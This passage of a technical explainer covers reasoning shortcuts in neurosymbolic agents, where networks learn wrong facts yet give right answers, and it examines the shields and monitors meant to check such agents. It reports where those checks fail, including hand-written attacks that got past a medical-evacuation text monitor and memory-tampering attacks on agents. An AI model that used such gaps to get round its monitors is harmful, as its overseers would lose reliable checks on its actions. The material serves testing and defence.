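With the swapped network, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian and waits at an empty crossing. The new rule is sensible and the layer applies it correctly, but the network's error becomes harmful because the rules now treat the two symbols differently.

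A reasoning shortcut therefore makes changing the norms without retraining the agent risky, because tests under the old norms may be weak evidence of how it will behave under the new ones. Retraining may not fix the error either. Marconato and colleagues describe developers who train the faulty network further with a new rule about stop signs. The network may learn to treat stop signs as red lights, which also satisfies the new rule.

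### How training produces the error

Labelling every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive, while recording whether the driver stopped is cheap. Developers therefore often train the network only on the final answer. It predicts how likely each set of facts is, and the rules turn these predictions into a probability for each answer:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summing over every set of facts c from which the rules derive y

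Training adjusts the network to make the correct answer y as probable as possible.

Suppose an image shows a red light, and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. Assuming the two are independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities also gives 0.92, so training on the correct answer, "stop", doesn't favor either version over the other.

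*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) expresses the problem as a relabelling α that changes the facts but not the answer:

β(α(c)) = β(c)

Arithmetic with images of handwritten digits, a standard test for such systems, has the same problem. If the only label is that two digits add up to 10, nine ordered pairs fit, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that the label gives no reason to prefer any of them. More examples can rule out wrong readings. Suppose the only training examples are images of 4 and 5 labelled 9, and images of 3 and 2 labelled 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. If the data also include two 5s labelled 10, and a 5 and a 3 labelled 8, only the correct reading fits all four sums.

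### Counting the mappings that fit

For small cases, we can count how many groundings would fit the training data. Consider mappings that always turn the same kind of scene into the same set of facts. If the training data cover every combination, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the number of mappings that produce only correct answers as

Π |S_y|^|S_y|, multiplying over all answers y

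where |S_y| is the number of different sets of facts that lead to answer y.

In the driving example, only one set of facts leads to "go", so the network has to map the empty road to itself. Three sets lead to "stop", and the network can map each of the three stopping scenes to any of them. That gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In 15 of the shortcuts, the network misses the pedestrian in at least one kind of scene, so the ambulance would drive at someone in an emergency. The other 11 would never cause that harm.

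In 2023, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found that the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's design. The driving example shows how each of these changes the number.

| Version of the driving task | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 |
| Rules: each of the four combinations requires a different action | 1 |
| Data: no training scene has both a pedestrian and a red light | 36 |
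| Objective: different scenes must also produce different facts | 6 |
| Network: each detector can respond only to its own object | 1 |

The combined scene is missing from the data, so the network can map it to anything. In nine of the 36 mappings, the network maps this scene to an empty road, so the car would keep driving the first time it met a pedestrian at a red light. The stricter objective rules out mappings that merge scenes, but it still allows the swap, which keeps all four scenes distinct. The last row is hard to achieve with a real camera because both objects appear in the same image.

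Complete training data do not always prevent a model from learning wrong facts. Suppose the answer is whether the number of ones among three bits is odd. Each answer fits four combinations of bits, so even when the training data include all eight combinations, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings from the true bits to the predicted bits give the correct answer every time.

The 2026 introduction gives two conditions under which correct answers guarantee correct facts. The count of shortcuts must be zero, and the rule component must be less certain of its answer whenever the network splits its probability between sets of facts that lead to different answers. Marconato and colleagues report that if both conditions hold, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right grounding. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and complete, correct rules.

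Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the same question as a constraint puzzle. In one example, a network sorts images into four classes that should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data require only that the first and last classes sum to 3, and that the middle two do as well. If each class must stand for a different digit, eight assignments meet these requirements, and seven of them are shortcuts. Specifying that the second class is 1 leaves two possible assignments.

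One check for shortcuts is to swap two values in the correct assignment. If the result still satisfies the constraints, there is a shortcut. But Takemura and colleagues show that a task can have shortcuts even when every such swap breaks a constraint. Suppose three classes should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the class before, with 0 following 2. Any single swap breaks a constraint, but the rotated assignment 1, 2, 0 satisfies them all.

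They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, as is checking whether an explanation is stable. Their search on BDD-OIA stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts, but it used only a few artificial examples, so the full training set may allow fewer shortcuts.

A shortcut can exist without training finding it. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 cases over ten training runs in which the answer was right but the digits were wrong. In all 94 the product was zero, because if one digit is zero, the other can be misread without changing the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all such errors occurred with 7 instead. Ordinary misreading would account for about 6.2 of the 9.4 errors per run, so most of them needn't reflect a systematically wrong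 grounding. But the pattern shows that factual errors can remain hidden wherever they don't change the rules' output.

Xu also found that Takemura and colleagues' method for grouping shortcuts by symmetry doesn't apply as written to four of their benchmarks, including BDD-OIA, because the method assumes that all symbols take values from one shared set. Xu doesn't dispute their counts.

### Measured gaps between answers and facts

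*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) notes that training on answers alone can produce near-perfect accuracy with wrong facts. Measuring how far answer accuracy exceeds fact accuracy requires a test set with labels for both. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues scored answers and facts separately with F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, with 100 as a perfect score. They tested DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, three methods of combining a network with rules, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

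| Task | Method | F1 for answers | F1 for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA, driving actions | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, sums | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| MNIST-AddMul, sums only | Semantic Loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| MNIST-AddMul, sums and products | Semantic Loss | 100.0 | 99.8 |

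MNIST-EvenOdd uses handwritten digits, but its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The network can therefore swap even and odd digits and still get every sum right. Random guessing would identify about one digit in ten, so digit accuracy near zero means the network is consistently wrong.

In MNIST-AddMul, the network identified almost no digits correctly when it learned only from sums, but almost all of them when it learned from sums and products together. It was evidently able to recognise the digits, but it couldn't learn from the sums alone which digit each image showed.

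The driving result is harder to interpret because BDD-OIA has 21 facts per scene and some of its labels are poor. A network that learned directly from the fact labels scored only 60.3 on them, so much of the shortfall from 100 is not due to shortcuts. It is more informative to compare DeepProbLog's fact score of 39.4 without fact labels with its score of 60.5 when it also learned from them. With the labels, its score for driving actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two versions by their driving decisions would therefore pick the one that scored lower on the facts.

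Marconato and colleagues also tested whether complete data would prevent shortcuts. They trained networks on every combination of digits or bits and kept 30 models per method that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Every model for the three-bit task had learned shortcuts, as had 82.9% to 100% of the digit-sum models, depending on the method. No model learned shortcuts when the network was forced to process each digit or bit separately.

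### Which agents avoid the problem

A reasoning shortcut requires a learned grounding. The Pac-Man supervisor reads its facts from the game, so training can't make it confuse a ghost with a wall. Similarly, if an engineer connects a door switch to the symbol "door open", the switch may break, but training won't change what its signal means.

Agents without a learned grounding can still have wrong facts. For example, a ghost may become scared just after the supervisor has checked a move, or the medical-evacuation agent's word list may miss an unusual phrase. These errors come from timing or incomplete definitions, and a tester can find them by inspecting the code or the list.

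A network that learned from labels for each individual fact is in between. It will make mistakes, but training penalises it for calling a pedestrian a red light. If the labels cover only some combinations of facts, it may still learn a wrong grounding for the rest. Testing such networks and correcting their grounding both require evidence about the facts themselves.

### What the earlier tests still establish

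The tests of the rule layer are still valid despite this. In the swapped car, the layer stopped the policy from driving on in 40 of the 1,000 decisions, and switching it off would have put people in danger. Marconato and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning shortcuts do no harm if a user needs only accurate answers that comply with the rules, in situations like those in training.

The tests still show that the rule layer changed these decisions in the tested situations, given the facts it received. A deletion test on the recorded facts can also show that a particular written rule was necessary for a verdict. Neither result establishes that the objects named in the rule were present, or that the agent would respond to them correctly under different rules. A tester of the swapped car can therefore report that the layer prevented 40 violations, but not that the pedestrian rule protected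 pedestrians in 25 of them, because those 25 cases involved a red light and no pedestrian.

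## Testing the learned inputs to the rules

The swapped car passes tests of its rule layer because those tests don't check the extracted facts. Researchers can check the facts by comparing them with human labels of the scene or with a simulator's record of where everything is, or by deliberately changing the scene.

### Four tests of the facts

The simplest test compares the extracted facts with human labels. For each logged decision, a person who hasn't seen the network's output records whether the image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. The tester then counts errors separately for each symbol and each combination of objects, because overall accuracy can hide a serious failure. If pedestrians appear in 4% of images, a network that never reports one is still right about pedestrians 96% of the time.

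Labelling is easy in a simulator because the true state is already available. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) placed a small robot at random positions on a simulated airport taxiway and saved 5,500 camera images, each with the robot's true position.

Once the labels exist, the tester can replace the network's output with them, rerun the reasoner and see which verdicts change. This shows which perception errors affect decisions. For the swapped car, no verdict would change under the present rules, so the tester should repeat the test with rules the designers might adopt later. Under the ambulance's emergency rule, the true facts would change the verdict in every scene with either a pedestrian or a red light, but not both.

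The tester can flip a single fact in the log without needing labels. If the log contains a pedestrian and no red light, deleting the pedestrian should change the verdict from "stop" to "go". If it doesn't, either another fact supports the verdict or the rule isn't working. Flipping each fact also shows where accurate perception matters most, which helps the tester decide what to label. The tester should discard flips that produce impossible combinations, such as a traffic light that is both red and green. The swapped car passes this test because flipping a fact tests how the rules respond to a symbol, not whether the symbol matches the world.

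The test that takes the most work changes the scene itself. The tester films the same crossing with and without a pedestrian and checks that "pedestrian" disappears from the facts and nothing else in them changes. In the swapped car, "red light" would disappear instead.

This test can also find errors that ordinary labelled images miss. Suppose a network reports a pedestrian whenever it sees a zebra crossing. If nearly all the pedestrians in the test images are on zebra crossings, and few crossings are empty, the network will score well. Testing it on an empty crossing and on a pedestrian away from any crossing would reveal the error. Editing photographs to create these cases is cheaper than filming them, but the network may react to traces of the editing. The tester should therefore also edit out something irrelevant, such as a litter bin, and check that the facts the network reports don't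 change.

### Splitting errors between facts and rules

When a verdict is wrong, the cause may be a wrong fact, a bad rule or both. To tell which, the tester needs the true facts and a correct verdict that doesn't come from the norm base. Suppose driving instructors watch 1,000 recorded scenes and decide whether the car should stop in each one. The tester then runs the rules on the extracted facts and on the true facts.

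| | Right with true facts | Wrong with true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right with extracted facts | 930 | 10 |
| Wrong with extracted facts | 45 | 15 |

The car's verdict is wrong in 60 scenes. Giving the rules the true facts corrects 45 of these, so perception caused those errors. The other 15 remain wrong, perhaps because the norm base has no rule about giving way to ambulances.

In the ten scenes at the top right, two errors cancel out. For example, the network classifies an ambulance's flashing lights as a red light, so the car stops, as it should, even though no rule requires it to stop for ambulances. Perfect perception would make these ten verdicts wrong, so the number of wrong verdicts would fall from 60 to 25 rather than to 15. The 930 scenes at the top left may also contain wrong facts that didn't change the verdict, so the tester still needs to compare the facts directly with the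 labels.

Kekatos and colleagues ran a related test on their medical-evacuation layer. Without the text monitor, five of the nine hand-written attacks got through, partly because the other monitors rely on its labels. The researchers then left the monitor off but supplied the labels it would have produced. Three of the nine attacks (33%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 12% to 65%) still got through, so missing labels explain only two of the five failures.

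In one of the three attacks, the agent writes a supposedly sanitised summary that still contains identifiers. Nobody can label that summary before the agent writes it. In another, the free text of a cargo manifest mentions ammunition, and a label on a casualty record doesn't describe the contents of a manifest. The third appears to be the attack in which only a word-list match identified the record as sensitive. In a simpler civilian test of an agent that handles personal data, the supplied labels were enough to stop all five attacks.

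The result shows a limit of replacing facts in a recorded log. If the agent creates documents or moves objects during a run, someone has to supply true facts while it is running. The supplied labels also matched the text monitor's output, so the test doesn't show how often that monitor is wrong.

### Shields that allow for perception errors

An ordinary shield treats every extracted fact as certain. Researchers have tried several ways to make shields account for perception errors, each with a guarantee that depends on different assumptions.

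In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023), neural networks give each fact a probability, and the rules turn these into the probability that each action is safe. The shield then adjusts how often the policy takes each action:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Here π is the original policy, π⁺ is the adjusted one, and P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy's actions in situation s. In one example, the network gives an obstacle ahead a probability of 0.8, and under the rules, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the policy is equally likely to accelerate or brake, and braking is always safe, the average safety is 0.64. The shield then lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.28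 / 0.64, or about 0.22.

Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is at least as safe as the original, according to the shield's own probabilities. If the network gives a real wall a probability of 0.01, the proof still holds, but the car may crash. The guarantee is useful only if the network's probabilities are accurate in the situations the agent meets.

The researchers tested the shield on three simulated tasks, with sensor networks that were over 99% accurate. During training, the shield led to 24.5% fewer violations than a conventional shield that rounded each sensor reading to 0 or 1. The reduction was similar with perfect sensors (25.7%), so it probably comes mostly from how the method trains the policy rather than from better handling of uncertain facts.

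One task also showed that correct facts may not be enough. In a car-racing game, the conventional shield caused 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensor readings didn't capture the car's inertia.

*Conformal shielding*, the method that Scarbro and colleagues tested on the taxiway, makes the network output a set of possible states instead of one. The shield allows an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. Labelled calibration images determine how large the sets must be to satisfy

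P(true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the designer will accept. This guarantee is an average over all images. With α at 5%, the sets could omit the true state in every image of a rare situation that makes up 4% of the data.

The guarantee also requires calibration images and later images to be *exchangeable*, as if someone had shuffled them together. The calibration images came from random positions, but a shielded robot visits some positions more than others. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave a safety guarantee for the shielded robot to future work and suggest collecting new calibration images from shielded runs and repeating the process.

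A model checker calculated how likely the system was to leave the taxiway or turn too far. Conformal shielding generally made these failures less likely than a shield that assumed perfect perception. But larger sets of possible states often left no action that was acceptable in every state, so the system got stuck. Success was more likely with sets designed to contain the true state 95% of the time than without sets. At 99% and above, the system got stuck so often that success became less likely.

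Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to estimate how often the network gives each output in each true state. They put a confidence interval around each rate and track every probability the intervals allow for the agent's current state. The shield permits an action only if its worst-case probability of being acceptable is at least β.

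In their small worked example, the agent is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that occurs 70–90% of the time in state 1 and 20–40% of the time in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is acceptable only in state 1 and β is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate a probability of 0.73 and allow it.

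The guarantee depends on the intervals containing all the true rates, which they do with a chosen probability over the random training data. If they do, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the minimum probability that an acceptable action keeps the agent safe for one step. With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, this lower bound is only 36%. In the taxiing test with those settings, 66% of runs avoided failure.

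Unlike the conformal guarantee, this one still holds if the agent visits some states more often than they appear in the training data. It fails if the error rates move outside the intervals, for instance because of fog that wasn't in the training images.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two methods on the same simulated taxiing task, with 200 runs per setting. The table shows each shield at the setting that gave the fewest failures.

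| Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The conformal shield failed less often mainly because it stopped nearly every run. When the researchers instead chose settings to maximize the number of safe finishes, 25% of runs finished safely with the conformal shield and 38% with a simpler shield that used single estimates of the error rates.

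On another set of taxiing data, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs and the single-estimate shield in 35.5%, again with each at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 should block more risky actions but increased the interval shield's failure rate from 25.5% to 34.0%.

The methods would also respond differently to the swapped car. An interval shield would learn from the labelled data that this network usually outputs "red light" for a pedestrian, so it could correctly infer a pedestrian from that output. A conformal shield would need larger prediction sets, so the car would get stuck more often. A probabilistic logic shield would pass the swapped probabilities straight to the rules.

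### Language models that supply facts and write rules

For an agent that works on websites or in office software, the relevant facts are often in text. The agent may have to interpret that text to determine whether a file is confidential or whether a user has agreed to its deletion. Designers increasingly use language models to extract these facts, and sometimes to write the rules.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, do both. GPT-4o reads a policy document and extracts each policy with its definitions, scope and source. It then translates the policies into rules in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". For example, a passage in the handbook of the software company GitLab becomes

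(is_confidential_data AND NOT user_authorized) IMPLIES NOT delete_data

GPT-4o then alternates between merging duplicate rules and splitting vague or compound ones into conditions that ShieldAgent can check. Human experts may review the result.

When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules that apply to it and plans how to check whether each condition is true. It can search the agent's history, ask a model a yes-or-no question or call a content-moderation service. Two small models trained for the purpose handle most of the searches and yes-or-no questions. A program then checks each rule against the resulting truth values. ShieldAgent then combines the rules using learned weights and compares how well they fit with and without the action.

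Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the truth values can be wrong. As a partial safeguard, they include rules about how facts relate to each other. For example, one rule requires private data to belong to GitLab's "red data" category. If the models mark a file as private but not as red data, the contradiction shows that at least one of those truth values is wrong. The rules can't detect two errors that are consistent with each other.

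They don't report a test that replaces the models' truth values with human ones. The closest evidence is how often each method identifies the rules that an agent broke, measured on attacks that tampered with the agent's memory or knowledge base.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Broken rules identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73.3% | 31.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 82.0% | 69.0% | 18.1% |
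| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 87.5% | 5.6% |

With the whole policy in its prompt, GPT-4o gave the right verdict far more often than it identified the right rule, so verdict accuracy would be a poor measure of its reasons. ShieldAgent did much better at both tasks. But a missed rule could result from a bad translation, a failed retrieval or a wrong truth value, and the rule-identification score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The attacks also targeted policies that the extraction step had found, so the benchmark provides little evidence about any policies it missed.

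Chen and colleagues also tracked how vague the GitLab rules were during revision, but they used GPT-4o to judge its own work. Even a precise rule can misstate the policy. A better test would have lawyers write rules for a sample of policies and compare the verdicts from the lawyers' rules and the model's rules on the same facts.

### What a solver fixes

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) examines what happens when a language model applies the rules itself. The study, reported in July 2026, comes from Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine built on a logic solver. It used 225 scenarios: 99 about requirements for British citizenship, 68 about an invented law on spacecraft crews and 58 about an invented construction-insurance policy. The researchers tested eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not every model on every subject. Each model received the text of the rules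 and a structured list of facts. It usually answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

The study focuses on "exception chains", in which one exception cancels another. Under the spacecraft law, crew members need 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (D). A person therefore meets the requirement if

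A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs.

| Subject | Model | Errors in March | Errors in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 (10.3%) | 1 of 68 (1.5%) |
| Spacecraft | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) |
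| Spacecraft | GPT-5-mini | 17 of 68 (25.0%) | No retest |
| Insurance | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 58 (3.4%) | 0 of 74 |
| Insurance | GPT-4.1-mini | 12 of 58 (20.7%) | 9 of 74 (12.2%) |

The April insurance test included 16 extra scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 improved even though its name and the prompt stayed the same. In March it had failed all ten runs of each of seven scenarios, so luck is unlikely to explain the change. By April the newer Claude Opus 4.7 made no errors on the spacecraft scenarios or the 74 insurance scenarios, but it got 2 of 20 harder insurance scenarios wrong. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at one reasoning setting and missed one at another. These errors are not a fixed limit of language models, but a user can't assume that a test result will still hold a month later or with different settings.

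The solver matched the expected answer in all 225 scenarios. Because the expected answers reflect the researchers' own formal version of the rules, this shows that the solver carries out those rules correctly, not that the rules capture the law. An author who isn't a lawyer wrote the expected answers for the insurance scenarios, and no insurance professional checked them.

A solver prevents errors in combining conditions, and its answers don't change when a language-model provider updates a model. But as Simpson and colleagues point out, it can't correct a missing legal source or a mistranslated rule. It also can't correct a wrong fact. This study couldn't measure factual errors because both systems received the facts in structured form, whereas in a real insurance claim someone would first have to decide whether a defect was in the design or the workmanship.

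### Correcting a wrong grounding

Once a tester has found a wrong grounding, developers can add labels for individual facts or train the network on another task that depends on the same facts. In the simplified driving example, 27 mappings fit the stop-or-go data, and we can count how many still fit after adding each set of labels or task.

| Added to the training data | Mappings that fit | Mappings that miss a pedestrian in some scene |
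|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 15 |
| Both facts, but only for scenes with a lone pedestrian | 9 | 3 |
| Whether each scene contains a pedestrian | 4 | 0 |
| Stop-or-go decisions under the ambulance's emergency rule | 4 | 0 |
| Both facts for every scene | 1 | 0 |

Labelling only the lone-pedestrian scenes prevents the swap, but the network may still miss a pedestrian who is next to a red light. Labelling pedestrians in every scene prevents that error too. Training the same network on the emergency decisions as well is equally effective and needs no fact labels, because the correct action in an emergency depends on which object is present. In the four mappings that remain, the network may still misread the traffic light when a pedestrian is present. That error doesn't change the decision under either set of rules, but it could under a third.

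Experiments by Marconato and colleagues show that both remedies can work, with limits. Training on products as well as sums almost eliminated errors in recognising digits, but a developer may not have a second task that rules out the wrong readings. On real driving images, fact labels raised the score for facts only to about that of a network trained directly on those labels, so further improvement would probably need better labels or a better network.

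Labels can be expensive, so it makes sense to start by labeling the facts that change verdicts when flipped, under current or planned rules. After retraining, the tester should compare facts with labels again, using scenes that weren't in the training data and that include rare combinations of objects.
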